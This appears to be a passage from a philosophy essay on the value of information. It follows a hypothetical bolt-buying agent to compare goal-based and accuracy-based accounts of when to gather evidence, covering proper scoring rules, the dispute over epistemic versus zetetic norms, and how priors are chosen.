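This expected error is smallest when x is 0.8, so the agent expects to lose accuracy by moving in either direction. Making itself certain that the steel is sound would raise the expected error to 0.20. If the measure were the plain distance from the truth, the agent would expect an error of 0.32 at credence 0.8 and only 0.20 at credence 1, so it would expect to improve by making itself certain. Philosophers call a measure *strictly proper* if any agent whose credences obey the laws of probability expects those credences to score better than any alternative. A strictly proper measure gives an agent no reason to want certainty without evidence.

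### Why an agent expects evidence to make it more accurate

The test that is right 90% of the time will move the agent's credence from 0.8 to either 0.97 or 0.31. The table compares the expected squared error of keeping the credence at 0.8 with that of updating. Each figure uses the probabilities the agent should have after seeing the reading.

| Reading | Chance of this reading | Expected error if it keeps 0.8 | Expected error if it updates |
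|---|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 0.74 | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| "Flawed" | 0.26 | 0.455 | 0.213 |
| Average | | 0.16 | 0.075 |

Strict propriety guarantees that the last figure in each row is no higher than the one before it, because after each reading the agent expects a smaller error from its new credence than from its old one. The average must then fall as well, here from 0.16 to about 0.075. A "flawed" reading would raise the agent's expected error from 0.16 to 0.213 by making it less sure about the steel, but the agent would then expect an even larger error from its old credence of 0.8. A perfect test would reduce the error to 0 whatever the result.

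With squared error, the expected gain from a test equals the average squared change in the agent's credence, which is about 0.085 for the 90% test. Any test that might change the credence therefore has some epistemic value. Even the test that is right only 70% of the time, which had no practical value for the bolt agent, would reduce the expected error from 0.16 to about 0.143.

The philosopher Graham Oddie proved the general result in 1997. As Pettigrew presents it, the result requires the same conditions on the evidence as Good's theorem, and a strictly proper measure of accuracy. Gathering evidence and updating on it then never lowers the agent's expected accuracy, and raises it whenever there is some chance that the evidence will change the agent's credences. Good's theorem, by contrast, guarantees a gain only if the evidence might change the agent's choice.

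Pettigrew notes that people often find the theorem puzzling. Under a strictly proper measure, an agent expects its current credences to be the best, yet by the theorem it also expects to do better by replacing them. The two expectations are compatible because an agent that decides to run a test is choosing a plan rather than a particular new credence. The plan yields one credence if the steel is sound and, usually, a different one if it is flawed. Everyone would prefer the plan of being certain of whatever is true, if it were available, and nobody thinks this preference shows that their present credences are wrong.

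As in the practical case, true evidence can mislead. In another of Pettigrew's weather examples, someone has credences of 10% in sun, 40% in wind and 50% in rain, and learns on a sunny day that it is not raining. Their credence in sun doubles to 20%, but their credence in wind rises to 80%, and their accuracy, as measured by the Brier score, drops from about 0.593 to 0.573.

The theorem does not determine which strictly proper measure to use, and the choice affects the figures. Pettigrew also describes the enhanced log score, under which a credence x in a true proposition scores log x − x and a credence x in a false one scores −x. If the agent scores its credences in "sound" and "flawed" this way, the expected gain from a test is proportional to the expected fall in entropy. The 90% test then provides about 50% of the benefit of a perfect test, compared with 53% under the Brier score. The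 difference here is small, but anyone who claims that epistemic norms fix a precise value for information has to say which measure is right.

### Inquiry that continues after knowledge

Many epistemologists would let the agent stop sooner than the theorem suggests. They hold that the aim of inquiring into a question is to know the answer, so an inquirer who knows it has no reason to continue. In *Inquiry beyond knowledge*, Beddor argues that this is wrong if people can know things without being absolutely certain of them. He describes a student, Tess, who knows that the Western Roman Empire fell in 476 but revised some time ago and has a credence of 0.96. Her teacher announces that the date will be on the test and gives the class five minutes with their books. Tess seems to have a reason to check the date, although she already knows it. Beddor gave a simplified version of the case to 100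 people online, and 90 answered that she should check.

On Beddor's own account, inquiry aims to make the inquirer's credence in the answer as epistemically valuable as possible. A credence of 0.99 in a truth is more accurate than one of 0.96, so if accuracy is part of epistemic value, Tess can still improve. Beddor uses an example to answer the objection that knowledge is good enough and anything beyond it is optional. A librarian offers a researcher two equally quick and pleasant books. One will give her knowledge of the answers she is looking for, and the other will give her the same answers with complete certainty. It would be odd to say that she may just as well take the first.

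He allows that epistemic value may include more than accuracy. Suppose a detective is certain that the butler is guilty because the gardener said so, and the detective is right. The gardener could easily have been the murderer and lied. A DNA test cannot raise the detective's credence above 1, but it would give that credence a basis that could less easily have misled him, and on some accounts of epistemic value this is an improvement. If so, the epistemic view can explain why an agent with a credence of 1 that its untested steel is sound could still have a reason to test it. The goals formula gives any such test no value, and Oddie's theorem does not establish a gain either, because it concerns changes in credence.

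Beddor's cases are good evidence against treating knowledge as the end of inquiry, but poor evidence that the reason to continue is independent of goals. Tess is about to sit an exam, and the people in the survey may have thought only that she should protect her mark. Beddor's other main character is a scientist who is offered a colleague's data on a drug she has already studied. She reasons that she would like to settle the matter, which Beddor describes as good means-ends reasoning. He holds that both women have epistemic reasons as well as practical ones, but someone who holds the goals view could accept everything he says about what they should do and attribute it all to their desires.

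Beddor takes Oddie's theorem to give Tess only a *pro tanto* reason to check the date, one that other reasons may outweigh. The theorem equally gives her a reason to spend the five minutes reading about the Second Punic War. Which inquiry she has most epistemic reason to pursue depends on how much improvement each would bring. Beddor admits that it is controversial to apply epistemic requirements to activities such as inquiry, since on a more conservative view they apply only to states such as beliefs and credences. He defends the wider use by pointing out that people seem to have epistemic reasons to draw inferences and consider hypotheses, which are also activities. But drawing an inference rarely requires giving up an hour or a sample of steel, so the comparison does not settle how much an inquirer should sacrifice for accuracy.

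### Blades of grass

If accuracy is worth having for its own sake, it is worth having about the number of blades of grass on a neighbour's lawn. Worse, answering such questions can be an excellent way to gain accuracy, because they are easy to answer and people usually have no idea of the answer.

For example, suppose the bolt agent has credence 0.5 that the number of pebbles in the factory yard is even, which gives an expected squared error of 0.25. Counting the pebbles would reduce that error to 0, while a perfect test of the steel would reduce an error of 0.16 to 0. If both take an hour and both propositions count equally, counting the pebbles improves expected accuracy more. The problem is worse under the plain Brier score if the agent has a separate credence in each claim of the form "there are at least 500 pebbles", "there are at least 501 pebbles" and so on. The score gives every proposition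 equal weight, and the claims about pebbles could easily outnumber the agent's claims about steel.

Pettigrew uses the blades of grass to explain why one should allow a weighted Brier score, in which some propositions count for more than others. A small expected improvement in one's credences about the fundamental nature of reality can then outweigh a large improvement in those about the lawn. In the factory, learning about the steel is worth more than counting pebbles if the score weights the steel more than about 1.6 times as heavily as the pebbles. Weighted scores are strictly proper, so Oddie's theorem still holds and the agent still expects to gain something by counting pebbles, though the weights determine how much.

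The remedy brings the inquirer's preferences back into the calculation if the inquirer's own concerns set the weights, and Pettigrew does speak of propositions that are more important "to me". Two agents with the same credences but different interests would then value the same test differently, as they do on the goals view. The two views can still differ, because a person may find cosmology important without planning to do anything about it, and the weighted score measures how accurate they are, not how well they act. But accuracy alone would no longer determine how much a piece of information is worth.

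A defender could try to derive the weights from something other than interests. Answering a question that bears on many others improves many credences at once, so the laws of physics would outrank the lawn even if every proposition had the same weight. This doesn't settle every comparison. Whether a batch of steel is sound bears on few other questions, and it is hard to see why it should matter more than the pebbles except that someone wants bolts made from it. Beddor mentions the option of requiring an agent to maximize epistemic value only for questions it is investigating or ought to be investigating. The pebbles would then not count unless the agent ought to be interested in them, and the account would need a further theory of which questions an agent ought to take up.

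### Trading one belief against others

Adding up accuracy across beliefs invites a different objection. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, objects to theories that explain what people should believe by what promotes epistemic goods, such as true belief. He calls these theories *teleological* and compares them with consequentialism in ethics, which judges actions by the value of their consequences. Consequentialists often have to accept that harming one person is right if it benefits enough others. Berker argues that a teleological theory of belief should likewise accept that one belief can be justified by the good it does for other beliefs, and that no epistemologist is willing to accept all such trade-offs the theory would allow.

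A hypothetical offer to the bolt agent shows the difficulty. The supplier has an archive that would settle a hundred questions, on each of which the agent has credence 0.5. It will open the archive only if the agent first makes itself certain that the present batch is sound, and stays certain. This would raise the agent's expected squared error about the batch from 0.16 to 0.20, but would remove an expected error of 0.25 on each of the other questions. If all the questions count equally, the total expected error falls by almost 25. If the agent should have whatever credences promote accuracy overall, it should become certain that the batch is sound. Yet its evidence about the batch has not changed and still supports a credence of 0.8.

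Berker expects his opponents to borrow from modern consequentialists, who have found several ways to forbid at least some trade-offs. He argues that these methods either cannot be applied to belief or fail to rule out the trades that nearly everyone rejects. Pettigrew reports a formal argument that accuracy-first epistemologists give for updating by conditionalization, which is that it has the highest expected accuracy of the updating plans available to an agent. But that argument assumes that the agent's credences do not affect what evidence it will get. The supplier's offer violates that assumption, so the argument does not answer the objection.

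The objection is much weaker against a claim about gathering evidence than against a theory of justified belief. Inquirers routinely neglect some questions to pursue others, and no one objects. If the agent spends its only hour testing the steel, it stays ignorant about the pebbles simply because its time is limited. A defender of the epistemic view could therefore let the evidence alone settle what the agent should believe, and use expected accuracy only to choose which evidence to gather. The supplier's offer would then be ruled out, because accepting it would require the agent to believe something its evidence does not support. But accuracy would no longer explain everything. If it is wrong to sacrifice one belief for the accuracy of a hundred others, the duty to respect evidence must have some other source, which the defender still has to explain.

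### An agent with no use for the answer

On the goals view, the agent paid per tonne may read a free laboratory report or leave it unopened. If an agent ought to maximize the expected accuracy of its credences, Oddie's theorem gives an argument for reading it. A perfect test would reduce this agent's expected squared error by 0.16, the same reduction as for the agent that cares about sound bolts.

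The epistemic reason to keep inquiring would also outlast any practical one. Pettigrew points out that an agent that cares only about a particular decision can reach a point where no evidence it has the resources to gather would change its mind, and further inquiry is then irrational. From the epistemic point of view, some possible piece of evidence would always improve the agent's position until it was certain of the answer, and few real tests provide certainty. The improvements shrink as the agent becomes more confident. After two independent "sound" readings from the 90% test, its credence would be 0.997, and even a perfect test could then reduce its expected error by only about 0.003.

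Once the report has a price, the epistemic view also needs an exchange rate between accuracy and bolts, which come in different units. Pettigrew says that an agent has to set this rate before it can work out the value of evidence, all things considered. If the agent counts a reduction of 0.01 in squared error as worth 1 unit of utility, the perfect test is worth 16 to the agent paid per tonne, and 46 to the agent that also saves 30 by avoiding bad bolts. If it counts a reduction of 0.1 as worth 1 unit, those figures are 1.6 and 31.6. At a price of 5, the agent paid per tonne should buy the test at the first rate and refuse it at the second. Neither the Brier score nor Oddie's theorem favours either rate. If the agent's own preferences set the rate, then a taste for accuracy is one of its terminal goals. Epistemic norms can set the value of information, in the sense of how much else an agent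 should give up for it, only if they also set the rate, and Pettigrew leaves that to the inquirer.

The remaining case, the free report, is the best one for the epistemic view because reading it takes nothing away from anything else. The view implies that an agent that cares only about its pay can be at fault for not reading the report, though the agent has no motive to read it and the view does not predict that it will. Willoughby would agree that an outsider can judge any agent against epistemic norms, but he denies that falling short of them matters in itself to an agent with nothing at stake.

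## The view that norms govern belief and goals govern inquiry

The goals view and the epistemic view each lack something the other provides. The value-of-information formula takes the agent's credences as given, so it gives no grounds for criticizing an agent that is certain its untested steel is sound. Accuracy-first epistemology does give grounds for criticizing credences, but it provides no way to weigh accuracy against bolts. An obvious response is to let epistemic norms govern belief and the agent's goals govern evidence-gathering.

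This is roughly what the philosopher David Thorstad, in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, describes as the traditional position in epistemology. Flores and Woodard oppose it in *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering* and collect statements of it from its defenders. Thomas Kelly, who devised the television example, held that people have instrumental reasons to run an experiment, but that such reasons don't affect what they should believe once the results are in. Brian Hedden wrote that rationality doesn't require people to seek evidence about things they don't care about, since no one has to spend the rest of their days reading Wikipedia. Stewart Cohen thinks that anyone who claims there is a non-practical duty to look for more evidence is confusing rationality with curiosity.

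The division fits intuitions about Max, who is permitted to cover his ears when he sees his colleague coming but has reason to believe her once he has heard her. However, it assumes that believing what one's evidence supports does not compete with inquiry for time and attention.

### Counting windows

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that the two do compete. ("Zetetic" means related to inquiry.) In her main example, someone in the window business needs to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has, and spends an hour outside Grand Central Station counting them. During that hour, the counter could learn a great deal about the people going by. The counter could also infer things from what they already know, such as the time in Shanghai or whether they have jogged more than ten thousand miles in their life. If they do much of either, they will lose count.

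Friedman proposes a norm for inquiry, the Zetetic Instrumental Principle (ZIP), under which anyone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to take the necessary means to do so. Someone counting windows has to concentrate on them, so under ZIP they may not form beliefs that would distract them. Yet epistemologists generally accept that people are always permitted to believe what they have excellent evidence for, and to come to know whatever they are in a position to know. If ZIP and these permissions are all epistemic norms, then epistemic norms both permit and forbid the same beliefs.

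The conflict gets worse if people are *required* to believe whatever their evidence supports, because the person counting passers-by then has two duties and cannot fulfil both. Saying that epistemic norms apply only to having beliefs, and not to forming them, does not help much, because that person would then be allowed to have beliefs about the passers-by that they were not allowed to acquire.

Friedman prefers to give up the blanket permissions, though she admits that this has a drawback. Suppose you should be working out your share of a restaurant bill, but you eavesdrop instead and learn that someone at the next table had 28 people over for Thanksgiving. Most epistemologists think that if you know something, your belief in it is justified, and that if your belief is justified, you were permitted to form it. On Friedman's proposal, you were not permitted to form this belief, so at least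 one of those principles is false.

A defender of the divided view can avoid this problem by denying that ZIP is an epistemic norm. Thorstad (2022) points out in *There are no epistemic norms of inquiry* that the tension may then be no more surprising than other familiar tensions between epistemic norms and what a person should do all things considered. Similarly, the law may permit a meal that a doctor forbids without being incoherent.

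Friedman expects this reply and finds it arbitrary. Epistemologists already study how people can gain knowledge when they form a belief, and she asks why they should ignore the effort that led up to that moment. She also notes that if ZIP is a practical norm, practical norms strongly influence what people may believe and when.

The defender should accept that last point, which requires only a small change to the divided view. An agent's goals govern which of its existing evidence it should think about, as well as what new evidence it should seek. Epistemic norms govern what it may conclude about the questions it considers. Friedman's example is compatible with this version because, as she says, the counter succeeds by ignoring evidence, not by believing anything the evidence doesn't support.

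How often the conflict arises also depends on the thinker's capacity. Friedman remarks that a creature with a far greater ability to record and process information might be able to count the windows while taking in everything else. An artificial agent with spare processing power would have to choose less often than a person, but any finite agent would sometimes have to choose, because there are always more comparisons to make. The bolt agent, for example, could compare the supplier's record with the weather, the day of the week and the price of coal.

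### Smoke outside the window

Thorstad holds that there are no epistemic norms of inquiry. He asks whether the arguments that led philosophers to posit special norms for belief also work for inquiry. One of these arguments is that people cannot believe something for practical reasons. Nobody can believe that God exists on the basis of wanting to go to heaven, but someone can look into whether God exists for that reason, just as they can look up the weather because they want to have a picnic.

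Another argument appeals to ordinary judgements. If the evidence shows that a man's son is guilty of a crime, people say he should believe it, however strong his reasons for not wanting to. Thorstad thinks judgements about inquiry follow the opposite pattern. If someone reading a stimulating philosophy book notices smoke outside the window, people say the reader should put the book down and investigate, even if the reader would learn more from the book. Similarly, people think a detective acts rationally when she goes home to her family each evening, although she could become more certain about the case by staying at work.

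Friedman argues that ZIP is epistemic, partly on the grounds that following it helps people gain knowledge. Thorstad replies that stopping for a sandwich on a long day of inquiry also helps people gain knowledge, and many epistemologists would not call a norm about sandwiches epistemic. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, also argues that the norms of inquiry are practical.

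The smoke example is weaker evidence than Thorstad suggests. A fire would outweigh any epistemic duty to finish a chapter, so the overall verdict would be the same whether or not there was such a duty. A fairer test would be a case in which nothing practical is at stake, such as the free laboratory report for the agent paid per tonne. Thorstad would allow that the prospect of gaining knowledge may give this agent a reason to read the report, but he denies that such reasons add up to a special kind of obligation.

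Thorstad's conclusion also does not establish that an agent's goals govern its inquiries. He thinks that how one ought to inquire depends on all of one's practical reasons, including moral ones. For example, he agrees with the philosopher Kristie Dotson that many people have a strong duty to gather evidence about the nature and causes of systemic injustice, and this duty presumably applies even to people with no interest in the subject. His view leads to the divided view only if all of an agent's practical reasons come from its goals. Otherwise, an agent whose only goal is to make bolts might still be obliged to find out whether its factory is poisoning the river.

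### Trusting people who do not check

Flores and Woodard defend epistemic norms on gathering evidence by looking at how people criticize each other. They argue that if people legitimately criticize each other epistemically for how they do something, that is a reason to think epistemic norms apply to it. Epistemic criticism typically involves trusting someone's word less because one thinks they have handled evidence badly. By contrast, people may morally blame a friend for lying without thinking the friend is bad at forming beliefs.

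One of their cases is Claire, who gets all her nutrition news from a single website that tends to promote fad diets. She believes its advice to put a spoonful of coconut oil in her coffee and sees no need to check. The advice happens to have scientific support, but the website gives no good evidence for it. Another is Gabe, who read a claim about the number of jobs in finance in an old magazine at his therapist's office. He assumed the magazine was current and repeats the claim. People who learned where Claire and Gabe got their information would trust them less on those subjects, as they would if Claire and Gabe had ignored evidence they already had.

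Flores and Woodard also challenge their opponents to say why norms should cover responding to evidence but not gathering it. Both can take effort, and drawing the right conclusion from a large body of information is often harder than looking something up. People are sometimes mistaken about what evidence they have, but they often know that another source is available. Flores and Woodard suggest that a duty to gather evidence need not take over people's lives, because other duties can outweigh it or it may leave people some discretion about when to fulfil it.

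Flores and Woodard make a good case that the boundary is vague, but their examples can be explained by overconfidence. Claire and Gabe are both more confident than their evidence warrants, and either could correct this by doing more research or by becoming less confident. If Claire had said, "A website I read recommends coconut oil, but I haven't checked," nobody would think less of her as a source. Flores and Woodard accept that people may withhold criticism from someone who admits relying on a quick search for lack of time. By the same standard, a bolt agent that reports a credence of 0.8 and says it comes from the supplier's record has not misled its customers. Overconfidence is already a fault on the divided view, so these cases do not establish a further duty to inquire.

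### One source for both kinds of norm

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen accepts that the two kinds of norm are in tension and tries to resolve it by giving them a common source. In *An instrumentalist unification of zetetic and epistemic reasons* (2021), he starts from the idea that inquiry has an aim, so a reason to figure out a question is also a reason to take the means to figuring it out. Epistemic instrumentalists explain reasons for belief in the same way. As Steglich-Petersen and Skipper define the view in *Instrumental reasons for belief*, a person has an epistemic reason to believe something insofar as believing it serves certain epistemic goals, such as believing truths and avoiding false beliefs. The window counter's reason to keep counting and their reason to believe the final total could then both come from wanting to know how many windows there are.

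Any such account has to explain why everyone has reason to follow the evidence. Sharadin (2018) argues in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence* that if this reason depends on people's individual interests, we have no grounds to expect that everyone will have it. He finds two existing solutions inadequate and offers another on instrumentalists' behalf. Willoughby's idea of an embedded goal also offers an answer, though he acknowledges that it does not cover an agent with a sufficiently strange goal.

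Other philosophers try to keep both sets of norms. Haziza (2023), in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, rejects Friedman's conclusion that the only genuine epistemic norms are norms of inquiry, and *On instrumental zetetic normativity* contends that Friedman misdescribes the instrumental side. Cao, in *Evaluative Epistemic Norms*, distinguishes norms for belief that guide inquiry from those used for evaluation, and agrees with Friedman that the first set needs significant revision. Such a distinction would suit the divided view, because one can judge a belief unsupported without telling the believer to spend time investigating it.

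If a complete unification succeeded, goals would govern both belief and inquiry, and the divided view would no longer differ from the goals view. However, the value-of-information formula would still include the agent's credences, which can differ between two agents with the same goal.

### Same goal, same record, different priors

Suppose that 39 of the supplier's last 48 batches were sound. Two agents see this record, and both want only sound bolts. Before seeing it, the first agent thought every long-run proportion of sound batches equally likely. For predicting the next batch, this prior is equivalent to having seen one sound batch and one flawed one. The agent's credence that the new batch is sound is therefore (39 + 1)/(48 + 2), or 0.8. The second agent began with great faith in the supplier, equivalent to having seen 951 sound batches and one flawed one. Its credence is (39 + 951)/(48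 + 952), or 0.99.

| | Credence 0.8 | Credence 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility without a test | 50 | 97.5 |
| Expected utility with a perfect test | 80 | 99 |
| Value of a perfect test | 30 | 1.5 |
| Value of a test that is right 90% of the time | 19 | 0 |

The 90% test is worth nothing to the second agent because even a "flawed" reading would leave its credence at about 0.92, above the 0.6 it needs to use the steel. If a perfect test cost 5, the first agent would buy it and the second would refuse.

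Both agents have pursued their goals without mistake and conditionalized correctly on the same record. If the second agent undervalues the test, its prior must be at fault. The epistemic half of the divided view therefore needs norms for the credences an agent starts with, as well as a rule for updating them. Pettigrew lists norms for starting credences among the things Bayesians look for. These norms matter more if a bad prior also stops an agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it.

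### Whether winning can pick a prior

Perhaps the agent's goal can supply the missing standard, if good beliefs are those that lead to good results. Pettigrew defines the practical value of a set of credences, in a given state of the world, as the utility of the option those credences would lead the agent to choose. If the only options are to use the steel or scrap it, credences of 0.8 and 0.99 have the same practical value because both lead the agent to use it.

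Once the agents can also buy a perfect test for 5, the one with credence 0.8 buys it and the other does not. If the steel is flawed, the agent with credence 0.8 ends up with −5 and the other with −150. If the steel is sound, they end up with 95 and 100. So the lower credence serves the goal better only if the steel is flawed. Deciding which credence is better overall requires knowing how likely that is, and the agents disagree about exactly this.

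Clifton and DiGiovanni, two AI safety researchers writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue for a general version of this conclusion. They consider several interpretations of the common idea that one should choose norms of rationality by seeing which ones "win", and find that none does much to determine what to believe.

It might mean avoiding plans that are certain to turn out worse than some alternative. Many standard arguments for Bayesianism show that an agent is open to such losses unless it behaves as if it had some prior and some utility function. But these arguments do not specify which prior, and both bolt agents avoid such plans.

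Winning could also mean doing well in the long run. If 80% of future batches are sound, the second agent's credence will eventually approach 0.8, but it will take about 900 more batches to fall to 0.9. Clifton and DiGiovanni add that long-run results assume an agent that can keep trying different strategies and observe how well each one did. They are concerned with decisions about advanced AI, where people may see only rough indications of the outcomes they care about and may be unable to undo a mistake.

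A third possibility is to trust whatever has worked in the past. By that standard the second agent's prior does very badly, since it assigned a chance of less than one in a trillion to exactly nine flawed batches out of 48, while the first agent's prior assigned one in 49. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept that a track record is evidence, but say it is a guide to future performance only if the mechanisms that produced it are still at work. People's gut feelings are quite good at judging character and poor at picking stocks, and we partly understand why. If the supplier replaced its furnace last week, the old record may be little guide to the new batch. The agent therefore needs beliefs about which mechanisms are at work, and it cannot justify all of those beliefs by their own past success without a regress.

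Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that beliefs must rest partly on principles whose authority does not come from performance. One is Occam's razor, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. Another is the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any. Applying indifference to the supplier's long-run proportion of sound batches gives the first agent's prior. They do not claim that such principles are objectively correct, and they compare choosing between them to reflecting on ethical principles. Where no principle settles the matter, they favour suspending judgement. An agent that could not choose between 0.8 and 0.99 would then have to say that a perfect test was worth between 1.5 and 30, which does not determine whether to pay 5 for it.

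### Selecting beliefs by their results

Someone who thinks goals are enough can reply that goals need not single out a belief directly, because they can select among ways of forming beliefs. An owner with a thousand bolt factories, for example, might give the agents in them a variety of priors. One batch of steel in five is flawed, and a perfect test costs 5. Agents that buy the test average 75 per batch, while agents that use the steel untested average 50. If the owner keeps the agents with the best results, the overconfident ones will disappear. This doesn't require the owner to have a view about how often the steel is flawed, and natural selection shaped human belief in a similar way without any views.

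This is not circular as an account of how agents come to have their credences. It shows that success at a goal can shape how much an agent values information, including by shaping its prior. But the process needs many trials, outcomes that the owner can measure, and a fairly stable environment.

The circularity appears when someone uses the results to *justify* a prior. The owner has reason to keep the winning agents for another year only if next year's steel will be like last year's. Clifton and DiGiovanni cite Yudkowsky's point about justifying Occam's razor by its past success. The hypothesis that the razor works until a certain date and then stops fits the past equally well, and the usual reason for dismissing that hypothesis is that it is more complicated.

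An agent that assesses its own prior faces the same problem. The second bolt agent expects a policy of buying the test to lose 3.5 per batch, while the first expects it to gain 25. If each asks which prior would better serve its goal, it will use its existing prior to answer. Passing such a test gives a prior little support. Even an agent that always expected patterns to reverse would pass, because it would conclude from its long record of failure that its method was about to start working.

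One reader of Clifton and DiGiovanni's essay suggested that Occam's razor might be more about which hypothesis would be easiest to disprove next than about which one to believe. The razor would then be advice about inquiry, and an agent's goals could perhaps justify it. But the bolt agent has to decide what to do with its steel before it has tested every hypothesis, so it still needs credences in those that remain.

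The circularity shows that goals must be supplemented by something else, either an epistemic norm or just the prior the agent happens to have. For example, a designer who knows that one batch in five is flawed can work out which prior will lead an agent to make the best use of its steel, but the designer did not learn that figure from wanting bolts. The circularity does not refute the goals view in favour of its rivals, though, because nobody has a non-circular proof of Occam's razor or induction either.

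## Do accuracy and usefulness rank evidence alike?

Whether goals or epistemic norms govern inquiry would matter less if both led an agent to the same evidence. Good's theorem and Oddie's theorem suggest that they might, since under the same conditions gathering free evidence never lowers expected utility or expected accuracy. But neither theorem ranks the available tests, which an agent has to do when it can run only one.

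### Two tests of the same steel

Suppose the laboratory offers the bolt agent a choice of two tests at the same price. Test A looks for a grain pattern found in half of sound batches and in no flawed ones. Test B flags about 36% of flawed batches and about 9% of sound ones. As before, the agent has a credence of 0.8 that the steel is sound, and it uses the steel at any credence above 0.6.

| | Credence after the test | Expected fall in entropy | Expected fall in squared error | Value to the bolt agent |
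|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 1 (probability 0.4) or 2/3 (probability 0.6) | 0.17 bits | 0.027 | 0 |
| Test B | 0.85 (probability 6/7) or 0.5 (probability 1/7) | 0.06 bits | 0.015 | 3.6 |

Test A removes three times as much uncertainty as test B and nearly twice as much squared error. Yet test A is worth nothing to this agent, because it will use the steel whether or not the laboratory finds the pattern. An alarm from test B lowers the agent's credence that the steel is sound to 0.5, so it scraps the batch. Scrapping avoids a loss of 150 on flawed steel one time in 14 and throws away sound steel worth 100 equally often, for an average gain of 3.6.

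In *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, De Lara and Gossner (2019) define an agent's *confidence set* as the credences at which every action that is best now would still be best. For the bolt agent, this set runs from 0.6 to 1. Test A always leaves the agent's credence inside the set, while test B sometimes moves it outside.

The size of a change in credence matters more to other agents. De Lara and Gossner show that when an agent's best choice shifts smoothly with its credence, the value of information is roughly quadratic in the change in credence. The expected gain under the Brier score is also the average squared change in credence, so accuracy and usefulness will often rank tests alike for such an agent, at least when the tests move its credence only a little. An agent that is indifferent between two actions, as the bolt agent would be at 0.6, gains even more from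 a small change, because slight evidence can make one action better than the other.

### The Brier score as an average over bets

Accuracy and usefulness ranked the tests differently because the agent had only one decision to make. Suppose instead that the agent can later buy a bet that pays 1 if the steel is sound and nothing otherwise. It does not yet know the price, q, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An agent with credence x that the steel is sound will buy the bet if q is below x.

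If the steel is sound, buying would have been right at any price. The agent misses the bets priced above x, each of which would have earned it 1 − q, so its average loss is

∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) dq = (1 − x)²/2

If the steel is flawed, buying would have been wrong at any price. The agent buys the bets priced below x and loses q on each, so its average loss is

∫₀ˣ q dq = x²/2

These losses are half the squared errors used in the Brier score. If the agent's credence that the steel is sound is 0.8, it loses an average of 0.02 if the steel is sound and 0.32 if it is flawed. Its expected loss is therefore 0.08, half its expected squared error of 0.16.

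The decision about the steel is itself a bet of this kind, at a price of 0.6 and with the stakes multiplied by 250. Using flawed steel loses 250 × 0.6, or 150, and scrapping sound steel forgoes 250 × 0.4, or 100. The same calculation gives the value of each test at other prices, with the stakes set back to 1:

| Price of the bet | Value of test A | Value of test B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.014 |
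| 0.7 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Average over all prices from 0 to 1 | 0.0133 | 0.0075 |

Test B is more useful at prices between 0.5 and about 0.72, and test A is more useful at higher prices. Each average in the last row is half the test's reduction in squared error. So test A does better on the Brier score because it is more useful on average over all these bets, but the bolt agent happens to face a bet for which test B is more useful.

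### Other weights, other scores

An agent might expect some prices more often than others, or expect higher stakes at some prices. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, combines the two in a weight m(q), which is the probability density of facing a bet at price q multiplied by the expected stakes at that price. The expected losses become

loss if the claim is true = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq

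loss if the claim is false = ∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq

Levinstein builds on a theorem that the statistician Mark Schervish proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). Schervish's method for comparing forecasters covers both scoring rules and simple decisions between two options. Any weights that are never negative produce a proper measure, meaning that no agent expects another credence to score better than its own. The measure is strictly proper if the weights are positive almost everywhere. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper measure also comes from some set of such weights.

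Weights produce proper measures because, at each price, an agent's own credence leads it to make the purchasing decision it thinks best. If it acted on a different credence, its decisions would change only at prices between the two credences, and it would expect to lose money on each change. If every range of prices has some weight, any other credence has a higher expected loss.

Equal weights give the Brier score, and weights of 1/(q(1 − q)) give the logarithmic score, which penalizes an agent more and more heavily as its credence in the truth approaches zero. The logarithmic weights are largest when q is near 0 or 1, where a bet concerns something the agent considers nearly certain. An agent's expected loss under the logarithmic score is its entropy, so the 0.17 bits that test A removes are also an average over bets. *Every pooling rule has its world* checks this correspondence in a betting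 game, using several rules for combining probabilities. A rule's excess losses, summed over every price with the logarithmic weights, matched the game's own figure in bits to four decimal places.

Two measures of accuracy can disagree about which of two options is better because their weights differ, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out for its combination rules. In Levinstein's example, Alice has credence 0.5 that her baseball team will win and can choose between two experiments. She can find out who is pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or she can take a 20% chance of learning the result for certain and an 80% chance of learning nothing. Under the Brier score, her expected loss is 0.1875 for the first option and 0.2 for the second, so she should find out who is pitching. Under the logarithmic score, the losses are about 0.56 and 0.55, so she should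 take the 20% chance.

The Brier score and entropy both rank steel test A above test B, but some other strictly proper measures rank B above A. One of these gives prices between 0.55 and 0.65 six times the weight of other prices. An epistemologist who wants to rank tests by accuracy therefore has to choose a measure first, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper measure to another.

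### A score as a summary of possible decisions

Levinstein assumes that all value is ultimately practical, which gives him a reason to prefer one score to another. A credence is valuable for the decisions it may guide, and an agent that does not yet know which decisions it will face can average the credence's value over the possible ones. This average is a proper score, and the right score for an agent depends on the decisions it expects to face.

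On this reading, the strict propriety that accuracy-first epistemologists need has a simple explanation. Levinstein doubts that closeness to the truth can explain it. Suppose someone will draw a ball at random from an urn holding one red, one green and one blue ball. If inaccuracy is plain distance from the truth, an agent with credence 0 in each colour has a total error of 1 whichever ball is drawn, while an agent with credence 1/3 in each has a total error of 4/3. It seems absurd to count the first agent as more accurate, but plain distance is a natural measure of closeness. An agent that values its credences for their use in decisions has no reason to adopt this measure, since no weights on bets would produce it.

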